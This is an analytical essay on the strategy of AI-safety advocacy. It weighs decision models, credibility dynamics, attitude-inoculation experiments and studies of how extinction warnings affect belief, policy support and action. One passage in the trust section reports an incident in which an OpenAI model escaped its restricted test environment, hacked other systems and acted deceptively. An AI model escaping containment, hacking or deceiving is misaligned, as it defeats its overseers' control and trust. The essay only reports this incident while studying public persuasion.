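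An early attempt that is unlikely to succeed is worth making only if failure would do little damage to later chances, because that damage will probably occur. By contrast, an early attempt with a 40% chance of success would be worth as much as waiting even if failure destroyed every later chance. Advocates have more to lose when the later attempt is more promising, though in the table they could still accept a fall of 11 percentage points in its chance of success.

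The nearest evidence about the size of d comes from reforms that failed in other fields.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an early success has a fixed value, but in practice legislators can amend a law. Suppose an early law is worth 0.5 and, if a later opportunity exists, there is a 50% chance that legislators will improve it until it is worth 1. With h at 0.2, the expected value of the early law rises to 0.7, and the break-even d moves from −0.03 to −0.09.

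Pindyck's pollution example shows a similar effect. If society could recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it after ten years, adopting it now would be worth $98 million more than waiting. He also notes that companies and consumers would probably put off some investment if they thought the policy might be reversed. AI companies might do the same under a law that is due to expire, so an expiry date could make the law easier to correct but less effective in the meantime. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, reversibility is a matter of degree, so asking only whether lawmakers can repeal a law is probably too crude a test.

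The model also has a single decision-maker, but several groups may act separately. Suppose each failure lowers the later chance of success by 15 percentage points. With the original numbers, one early attempt is worth 0.424, slightly more than the 0.40 from waiting. If a second group makes a similar attempt that fails whenever the first one does, the total value falls to 0.328. Each group might judge its own attempt worthwhile, but together they would do better to wait. A second attempt that could win over different legislators would be more useful, because it would add a new chance of success as well as a risk of damage.

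If ten groups make honest but imperfect estimates of d and decide separately whether to act, the one that most underestimates the damage is the most likely to go ahead, and the others may share the harm.

Finally, attempts differ in how publicly they fail. A clause that a committee quietly drops may do less harm than a bill that a governor vetoes after months of campaigning, but the quiet attempt may also have had a lower chance of success. In the table, cutting p1 from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the acceptable damage to about a fifth of its earlier value, so a quiet attempt with such poor odds would have to be much less harmful than the public one.

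### Credibility as a stock

The model puts all the damage from failure into one number, d. Models of credibility describe one way that damage could build up. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it is then in their interest to "cash in" on their reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply this kind of game theory to politics.

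Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, treat credibility as a score between 0 and 1. Their main example is a seller of used phones who knows which ones are defective. After each sale or honest disclosure that affects the score, it changes as follows:

new score = (1 − ρ) × old score + ρ × latest result

The latest result is 1 if the seller discloses a defect and 0 if a buyer catches the seller hiding one. An undetected lie leaves the score unchanged. The number ρ determines how quickly the score responds.

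If ρ is 0.1 and the seller's score is 0.8, one detected lie lowers the score to 0.72, and the seller needs four honest disclosures to get back above 0.8. A seller who starts at 0.2 loses only 0.02 from a detected lie and gains 0.08 from an honest disclosure. Under this rule, a well-respected adviser loses more from a mistake than a newcomer. This fits the argument that safety advocates risk little with politicians who have never heard of them.

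If the later chance of success is proportional to credibility, the score can be used in the two-period model. A fall from 0.8 to 0.72 would reduce p2 from 0.5 to 0.45, so d would be −0.05, well short of the break-even of −0.19. One failure would have to destroy more than a third of the advocates' credibility to reach the break-even through lost credibility alone. Any new opposition would reduce p2 further.

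Warnings about AI are hard to judge in hindsight, because a warning of a 10% chance of disaster may have been accurate even if no disaster happens. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose own information is unreliable. In the extended model, the public has more trouble telling who is honest, so opportunists can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully exposed. Honest advocates could also suffer, because their reasonable mistakes may look like exaggeration.

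In the phone model, sellers also gain no trust by correctly claiming that a phone is in good condition. They gain it only by admitting a defect and losing a sale. If the same were true of advocates, they would gain nothing from a warning that comes true, which seems wrong. But it is more plausible that people earn trust by saying things against their own interest. An advocate who tells an official that a new model is less dangerous than expected gives up a chance to press for regulation, and the official may have more reason to listen the next time.

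Arcaklioglu and Eksin also test whether a seller should build up credibility and then exploit it by lying. When the score adjusts slowly, no such cycle earns more than keeping credibility at one well-chosen level. In their simulations, cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal. Policy windows resemble seasonal demand, which gives some support to advocates who want to save their influence for a better moment. But a seller knows roughly when the busy season will come, and loses credibility by lying. An advocate can lose influence by making an honest but unpopular request, so the loss may depend less on whether the claim was true than on how much politicians would have to do to meet the request.

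## Laboratory research on attitude inoculation

If failure damages only the reputation of the people who failed, a new advocate with a clean record can take over. Attitude inoculation would be harder to overcome, because a listener who has heard a weak argument rebutted may resist a stronger one, even from someone else.

Psychologists usually study inoculation as a way to protect beliefs they consider correct, such as confidence in vaccines. The worry about AI is that inoculation could instead protect the belief that advanced AI needs no special rules. Safety advocates would attack that belief, and their critics would provide the rebuttal.

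### McGuire's experiments

The psychologist William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, started from the idea that people avoid arguments against their beliefs. They become very confident of beliefs that nobody around them questions, but get no practice defending them. He compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to infection.

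Inoculation, on his account, has four steps:

1. A person holds a belief.
2. Something makes them realise that others could attack it. Psychologists call this threat, and it motivates the person to prepare a defence.
3. They meet a weakened attack together with a rebuttal, which gives them answers to use.
4. Later they meet a strong attack, and their belief falls less than it otherwise would have.

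*The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that people need a certain amount of threat before they start defending their attitudes, but that more threat beyond that does not necessarily produce more resistance.

McGuire tested the theory on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs that students generally took for granted. One was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A rebuttal message on this belief raised the objection that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, then refuted it in detail. An attack message developed two objections at full strength. Each message was about 600 words. McGuire told the students he was testing their analytic thinking. Each student read a different combination of messages on different beliefs, then rated their agreement with all four on a scale from 1 to 15.

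| What students read about a belief | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Rebuttal, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Rebuttal, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Rebuttal and supporting arguments, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |
| Attack, then rebuttal of the same objections | 12.31 |

The attack alone lowered agreement by 2.5 points. Reading a rebuttal of the attack's objections beforehand prevented almost all of that drop, but reading a rebuttal of different objections prevented almost none of it. Students who had also read arguments for the belief resisted new objections fairly well.

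In McGuire's experiment, a rebuttal worked about as well after the attack as before it. If this holds in politics, critics of AI regulation can wait for the advocates' best case and answer it then, so a weak early attempt gives them less of an advantage than the inoculation analogy suggests. But McGuire ran the whole experiment in single two-hour sessions, and he thought longer gaps might reveal differences.

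McGuire's procedure did not depend on whether the messages were true. He told the students afterwards that the messages were propaganda and had not necessarily been written with regard for the evidence. His theory allows a rebuttal to protect a mistaken belief about AI as well as it protects a sound belief about teeth.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen et al., 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961. The final sample was 679 students from Dutch universities. The experiment tested two beliefs, that antibiotics had been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. Some students read a rebuttal of arguments against these beliefs two to seven days before a strong attack on them. Agreement fell by 1.40 points among these students and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand, so the rebuttal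 reduced the drop by about 37%. Reading only supporting arguments gave no protection.

The result was clear for education, but for antibiotics the difference between inoculated and untreated students could easily have been chance. The inoculated students also began slightly lower, at 12.91 against 13.13, so they finished only 0.6 points above the untreated group. That initial gap could also have been chance, but the weakened objections may have persuaded a few people despite the rebuttals. An early argument for AI regulation might likewise persuade some listeners even when critics answer it well.

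### Size, spread and duration

Banas and Rains pooled the results of later experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. According to Fransen and colleagues, the average effect compared with no treatment was an f of 0.21, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average inoculated person is more resistant than roughly two-thirds of untreated people. The advantage over reading only supporting arguments was about half as large. Banas and Rains could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

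McGuire's finding that a rebuttal gave no protection against new objections has not held up well. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, an article on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation, reports that a meta-analysis found rebuttals equally effective whether they addressed the same arguments as the later attack or different ones. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* calls the findings mixed, since some studies show more resistance when the arguments match. McGuire's own two earlier studies did find protection against new objections. They had left days between the rebuttal and the attack, and he suspected that this delay mattered because people need time to think of their own arguments.

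That should worry safety advocates more than the 1961 table does, because years may pass between one AI bill and the next. But protection also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a written message could protect people from a misleading petition, which suggested that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. The message's effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among people who reread the message after about eight days, the effect at 29 days was 0.48. The best predictor of how long the effect lasted was how much of the message people remembered.

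*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, reports that inoculation effects last at least a week and can last three months or more with brief reminders. Even three months is short compared with the gap between legislative sessions, so one critical article about a bill would probably leave little resistance by the following year. Lobbyists who keep repeating the same answer could make the resistance last much longer, but their persistence would then matter more than the original mistake.

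Newer meta-analyses mostly measure a slightly different outcome, whether people believe false information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of accurate information by 0.20. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 33 experiments and found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general.

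This is somewhat reassuring for advocates, because if the same skill applied to AI, people who had seen through a bad argument for regulation might be better at recognising a good one. However, researchers design games and videos of this kind to teach discernment, and a lobbyist rebutting an AI bill has no reason to tell legislators which arguments for it are sound. McGuire's method, in which people read answers to one side's objections, is closer to a fight over a bill.

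### Warnings without a rebuttal

People can also become harder to persuade without hearing any counterarguments. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that experimenters usually avoid telling participants that a persuasive message is coming, partly to maximize the message's effect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reported two experiments that tested warnings about AI persuasion on Americans. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot had instructions to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

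Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the chatbot's position. The general warning reduced that movement by about 46%. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. Across both kinds of warning, the reduction was 48%. In the second experiment alone, the effect of the general warning fell just short of statistical significance. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall.

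Fransen and colleagues would not count this kind of warning as inoculation in McGuire's sense. Inoculation strengthens a belief on a particular topic, whereas the warning helps people recognise that somebody is trying to manipulate them. Orchinik and Rand gave participants no answers to the chatbot's arguments and did not need to know those arguments in advance.

A similar warning could be useful to opponents of AI regulation, who could tell legislators that a campaign group is about to present one-sided evidence. They could do this even if the group has never made a weak argument, so holding back would not protect advocates. But people may react differently to a warning about human campaigners than to one about chatbots, particularly if they already know and trust the campaigners.

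### Conditions for a transfer to AI risk

Weak early arguments for AI regulation can inoculate people against it only if those people already oppose regulation, notice the arguments being rebutted, and later hear similar ones.

Most people probably had no settled view of AI risk in 2023, and this is a serious objection to the claim because a rebuttal cannot protect a belief that a person does not hold. Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students whose agreement with either belief was below 10 out of 15, because the experiment needed people who were fairly sure to begin with. Many members of the public would have failed a similar test about AI, as would the policymakers who, according to Alfour, had never heard of superintelligence.

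Engineers and legislators did have views, and they have more influence over a bill than the average voter. A software engineer may have been confident that language models were ordinary tools, and a legislator may have opposed new technology rules for years. This reply narrows the claim to that small group.

However, those with the firmest views may also have heard the arguments before. McGuire warned that some of his findings might not apply to controversial beliefs, because people who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to prepare. One more failed argument may therefore add little resistance in an engineer who has spent years disputing AI risk online, unlike a student who has never heard an objection to brushing their teeth. The best candidates for inoculation are people with confident but unchallenged opinions, and nobody knows how many legislators fitted that description.

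Later research has found that inoculation can work on disputed subjects. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, found support for inoculation when people had to defend a contested belief in a group. A legislator who speaks against an AI bill in committee does something similar, and may have better answers afterward than one who only reads a briefing. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested inoculation against rumours about American elections. Participants read a rebuttal of a rumour, such as the claim that fraud had changed election results, and then a full article promoting the rumour. They were less inclined to accept the article's claims, and knew more facts about elections, than people who had first read about remote work.

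People who start without the protected view may still acquire it from the rebuttal. The Communication Initiative describes "therapeutic" inoculation messages, which first change an attitude and then make the new attitude more resistant. A politician whose first contact with AI risk was a persuasive article against SB 1047 might have formed an opinion and learned to defend it at the same time. The lack of a settled view therefore weakens the claim but does not rule it out.

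People also have to notice the rebuttal. McGuire's students had five minutes with each message and had to underline its main points, while a busy legislator may see only a headline. Newsom's veto message was probably harder to miss, at least in California's legislature. But Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover, so any inoculation probably made people resistant to rules based on a model's size or cost, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. Advocates could respond by designing the next bill differently.

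Some later arguments will resemble earlier ones more closely than others. In 2023, advocates often had to describe abilities that AI might have one day, and critics could answer that nobody had seen them. By 2026, advocates could point to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, so that answer no longer applied. A renewed warning about machines escaping human control might sound much more familiar. In some experiments, resistance spread to new arguments, so it could still affect both arguments here.

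### Effects that look like inoculation

Inoculation means that hearing an earlier exchange made a later argument less persuasive than it would have been. A senator who rejects a warning in 2023 and a better one in 2026 might have rejected the second even without hearing the first, so researchers need to compare the senator with similar people who missed the earlier exchange.

Distrust of the speaker can also look much like inoculation. If legislators reject a new argument from a group they consider alarmist but accept it from a respected scientist, the group has a reputation problem and the argument is still usable. Earlier warnings that did not come true could produce this distrust even if no one rebutted them. Advocacy can also fail for wider political reasons. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* found that where political trust was low, health advocacy about COVID-19 vaccines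 backfired, while inoculation against vaccine misinformation worked. A hostile reaction to a safety campaign is therefore poor evidence that critics had inoculated the audience.

Opponents may also prepare an audience deliberately, by writing a weak version of the case for AI regulation and refuting it before any advocate has spoken. McGuire's experiments are closer to this than to a failed campaign, because he wrote the weakened attacks himself and chose which ones to rebut. An early attempt may help opponents by giving them real quotations and badly drafted clauses to criticise. Only the damage from that extra help is attributable to the attempt, since opponents could have done the rest without it.

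### Testing the claim

None of these experiments tested the full sequence with arguments about AI risk. Experiments that record people's reactions to a single message about extinction can't test it either, because they leave out the earlier argument and its rebuttal.

A direct test could randomly assign people to read a weak argument for AI regulation with a rebuttal, the weak argument alone, or something unrelated. Weeks later, everyone would read a stronger argument. If only the group that had seen the rebuttal resisted it, that would support the inoculation claim. Half of each group could receive the stronger argument from a new speaker, to separate inoculation from distrust of the original speaker. Another group could read a weak argument invented by critics, as a comparison to show how much harm comes from the advocates' own words. Fransen and colleagues recommend measuring beliefs before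 the treatment, after it, and again after the attack (here, the stronger argument). Legislative staff and software engineers would be more useful participants than students, though harder to recruit.

Until someone runs such a test, the Dutch replication gives a rough idea of how large the damage could be. If inoculation made a later argument 37% less persuasive, and the chance of passing a law fell by the same proportion, the later chance of success in the two-period model with its original numbers would drop from 50% to about 31%. That is almost exactly the break-even point, where trying early and waiting are equally good.

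This calculation assumes that critics inoculated every legislator whose vote mattered, and that the effect lasted until the next bill. If they reached only a third of those legislators, the chance of success later would fall by about six percentage points, and trying early would be clearly better. If the effect also faded, the damage would be smaller still. But McGuire's rebuttals prevented nearly 90% of the fall when the attack used the same objections minutes later, so a legislator who has just been reminded of the answer to an old argument could be much harder to persuade with it.

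## Experiments on extinction messages about AI

Inoculation requires a rebuttal, but a warning about extinction could also fail without one. It could frighten people into changing the subject, or make the speaker sound like a crank. Researchers and campaigners have tried such warnings on members of the public, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Five outcomes are easy to confuse:

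- **Belief in the risk** is how likely or serious people think an AI catastrophe is.
- **Support for policy** is whether they favour a measure such as a regulator or a pause.
- **Willingness to act** is whether they would sign a petition, contact a representative or join a campaign, and whether they do it when they get the chance.
- **Trust in the messenger** is whether they find the speaker or the message credible.
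- **Response to a later message** is how they react when somebody warns them again.

An extinction message can move a reader's beliefs and attitudes in different directions. One reader might come to think extinction more likely and decide that nothing can be done. Another might support a new regulator while thinking that its proposer was exaggerating. Reputational cost would show up as lower trust in the messenger, and option cost mainly as a worse response to a later message.

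### Belief in the risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In 2024 the researchers recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

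The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Even after reading about extinction, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

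Extinction messages did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. Campaigners against biased or abusive AI have feared that extinction warnings would draw attention away from their cause. Losing that attention would have been an option cost for people who never issued the warnings, but these experiments show little sign of it.

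A master's student at the University of Oxford tested longer texts on 1,200 Americans, who read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained how powerful AI might lead to a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one stressed promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that focused on the danger raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of people who read no article, and its readers were a third as likely to choose the lowest. But each tone had only one article, so other differences between the texts may explain part of the result. The student also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

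Concrete stories seem to help too. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, short stories about AI harms raised concern more when they followed an individual victim than when they gave statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only invented one. The others came from news reports. An invented story could later damage its tellers' credibility, which is the risk Leicht saw in the pathogen warnings.

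*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a study of a live audience at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026, he spoke for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if its development went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

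| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The event seems to have persuaded newcomers most, although they started with similar estimates to everyone else. But people who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are unusual. The audience's median estimate before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Forty people who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. If those who disliked the talk were less likely to answer again, the true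 shift was smaller than the measured one.

Belief in the risk of extinction from AI rose at least a little in experiments with headlines, articles and stories, and at a live event. That counts against the simplest version of the worry, that hearing about extinction makes people believe in it less. But researchers measured nearly all these changes within minutes or hours of exposure, and belief is only the first of the five outcomes.

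### Support for policy

The Oxford experiment is the most useful one on policy because it had a control group and tested support for specific measures, such as having a federal agency regulate AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. The hopeful article raised it most on average, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that hope works better than fear. Readers who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, which gives campaigners a reason to explain how a measure would work as well as why it is needed.

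The fear article drew the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. A message can therefore raise support for one measure more than for another. Advocates who want a competent regulator may do just as well with a hopeful message, while those who want a pause may have to frighten people.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about policy in one experiment and about a petition for responsible AI development in another, but the main text of their article reports results only for beliefs about risks and benefits. Those results don't show whether the messages changed people's views on policy.

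In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes support for six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

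If this is true more widely, a discredited extinction warning may do limited damage to support for such policies, since many of their supporters never relied on it. It would damage support for a pause more, because the case for stopping development depends more on severe future risks. However, Engagious did not publish sample sizes or scores, and focus groups are usually too small to show how common an opinion is.

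Supporting a policy is also easier than giving it priority. The Harvard audience answered a question, based on the Center for AI Safety's statement, about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Most people are harder to persuade. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a study of attitudes to extinction from any cause, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. People thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority, and reasoned arguments did little to change how important they thought prevention was. A headline that makes extinction seem slightly more likely would still leave most people's estimates well below 30%.

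### Willingness to act

Extinction messages do worst at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

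Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The study used maximum difference scaling, which shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them works. Suppose four messages would persuade 12, 10, 8 and 4 people in every hundred to contact their representative. The fourth would rank last whenever all four appeared together, even though it helps. If all four put people off, one would still rank first. A low rank is therefore not evidence of backlash, which researchers could detect only by comparing the results with those of people who had seen no message. The test also doesn't show that messages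 about jobs mobilise people, since calling a message compelling is much easier than acting on it.

Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, it planned to test how different AI harms affected people's intentions and whether they took steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. In a trial completed in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, eleven in all. According to summaries by people who work on AI advocacy, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

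The index seems to score the harms relative to one another, since the leading harm scored exactly 100. The score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of the people who read about extinction acted. The result is still better evidence of weak mobilisation than the American test, because people read about a harm and then had a chance to act. But it doesn't show that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act. That would require those readers to sign less often than similar people who had read nothing.

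The two tests gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in America and well below environmental harms in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so the rankings are hard to compare directly. The American focus groups suggest another reason for the difference, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with political action.

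In the British trial, anger predicted action, but fear and the other emotions did not. In the Oxford experiment, fear was associated with support for a pause. These findings can both be true, because signing a petition takes more effort than agreeing with a pause in a survey. Oxford participants who read either the fear article or the hopeful one were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about AI risk. Neither study assigned emotions at random, so angry people may have been more willing to act from the start.

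Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low rank of extinction partly to people's tendency to avoid thoughts of their own death. They expect most people to notice such a message and then dismiss it. They did not examine this explanation in their ranking test, and other results fit it only partly. People who read about extinction came to believe in it more, and some said they wanted to read further. It seems more likely that many people accept the warning but see nothing useful to do about it. The largest protest yet held specifically about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, although polls find that far more are worried.

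In the two-period model, weak mobilisation would make an early attempt less likely to succeed, so even a little damage from failure could make the attempt not worthwhile. But nobody has shown that an extinction campaign causes such damage.

### Trust in the messenger

The Oxford student also asked how credible people found the articles. They found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect on perceived risk, but it still raised perceived risk and support for a pause the most. Campaigners who tested only those two outcomes would choose the fear article without noticing that readers trusted it less. If that distrust extended to the writer, an apparently successful article would have damaged the writer's reputation. The experiment did not test whether readers would discount the same writer's next article.

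Citing famous people may not make warnings about AI more persuasive. In its first round of dial tests, Engagious cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of the incident, which most participants had not heard of, and participants found the prospect of catastrophe much more plausible.

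Besides including the incident, the second version of Engagious's script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. No group heard the new script without the incident, so the results don't show how much the incident contributed, or that events persuade people when experts cannot.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a less formal survey by the research group AI Impacts, supports the same conclusion. It tested several arguments for AI risk on the American public. The argument from expert opinion did worst, and the ones that did best described ordinary human processes getting out of control. Campaigners have relied heavily on expert opinion since the extinction statement of 2023, whose main appeal was its list of signatories.

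One reason could be that listeners doubt the speakers' motives. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a POLITICO poll from September 2026 in which only about half of American adults said that AI leaders who issued warnings believed them. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Listeners may suspect that a chief executive who calls a product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is.

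These results mostly concern company leaders. A campaign group or an independent scientist may have a better reputation with the public, or no reputation.

### The nearest thing to backlash

The tests include two apparent moves away from an extinction message. One was at Harvard, where two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might absorb human values from the text they learn from. But a shift in two people could easily be chance, and the two may have had good reasons. Ten people at one event are too few to show whether experts become more sceptical when they hear the full case. If they do, advocates should worry, because politicians ask experts for advice.

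In the AI Impacts survey, more people lowered their estimate of AI risk than raised it after reading an argument for the risk together with counterarguments. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports about 570 participants and an average rise of 1.3%. The results also differed significantly depending on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so the questionnaire's format may partly explain such a small change.

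A reader commented on the AI Impacts blog that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the sign of the effect. That is a shift away from the position advocates support, but the argument for risk did not cause it by itself, and the counterarguments may have been persuasive. The shift would be backlash if people who read both sides ended up more sceptical than people who read only the counterarguments. This comparison would be easy to run.

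The result still matters because public warnings almost always draw replies. A campaign that raises concern among people who see only its material may lower concern among people who also see the replies. This effect differs from attitude inoculation, which concerns resistance to a later argument.

None of these studies shows that an extinction message alone reduced the general public's belief in the risk or support for policy. The conservatives in the first round of dial tests were merely unconvinced.

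Averages could still hide backlash in a minority. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, belief rose by 0.28 points on average, but the average would be the same if 80% of readers moved up by 0.4 points and 20% moved down by 0.2. This minority could matter a great deal if it included legislators, software engineers or people who already disliked safety advocates. Researchers could look for it by registering in advance which groups they expect to react badly and recruiting enough people from each.

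### What one message cannot show

Safety advocates have been repeating extinction warnings since 2023, but almost every participant in these studies encountered only one text or event. Repetition might make people tired of a warning that first alarmed them. It could also make an unfamiliar idea seem normal, as some advocates of an early pause hope. Studies that test a single exposure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

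Many participants in Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments, including those in the control groups, had probably already seen news of the pause letter or the extinction statement. The experiments therefore measured the effect of one more message. If the 2023 coverage had already made people more sceptical, comparing the control group with the readers would not have shown it, because both groups would have been affected.

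Published accounts conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. According to one, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found a drop from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more communication about existential risk. If true, this would look like the missing evidence of fatigue. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, write that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls.

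Their description is more credible because the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each country only once, in June 2025, and a single survey cannot show a change over two years. The fall from 67% to 36% would have to come from a comparison with an earlier poll, which might have used different wording or covered different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues mention other polls that suggest declining concern about AI harms, so the two figures may have come from sources that measure different things. Without two surveys of similar people using the same question, the fall should not count as evidence of fatigue. Even a real fall would not show that warnings had caused it, since people were also using AI more often and may have become comfortable with it.

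### The missing experiment

The most helpful experiment would have to last for months and include a failure. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive no extinction warnings, one warning, or one every two weeks from a fictional campaign group. Some of those who received warnings would then learn that the group's bill had been defeated, while others would not be told the outcome. Later, everyone would read a new warning based on new evidence, with half receiving it from the same group and half from a group they had never heard of.

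As in the inoculation test, including the unfamiliar group would let researchers separate distrust of the original speaker from damage to the cause. If repeated warnings did harm even when people heard nothing about a defeat, campaigners would have more reason to worry about repetition than about losing. Researchers would need to record all five outcomes, including whether people signed a real petition, because belief could keep rising while trust and willingness to act fell.

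The study would also have to be large. If 25% of people would normally sign the petition, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. Social Change Lab's trial had roughly 315 people per harm, assuming equal groups, so it could reliably detect a backlash only if the share signing fell by at least about nine percentage points.

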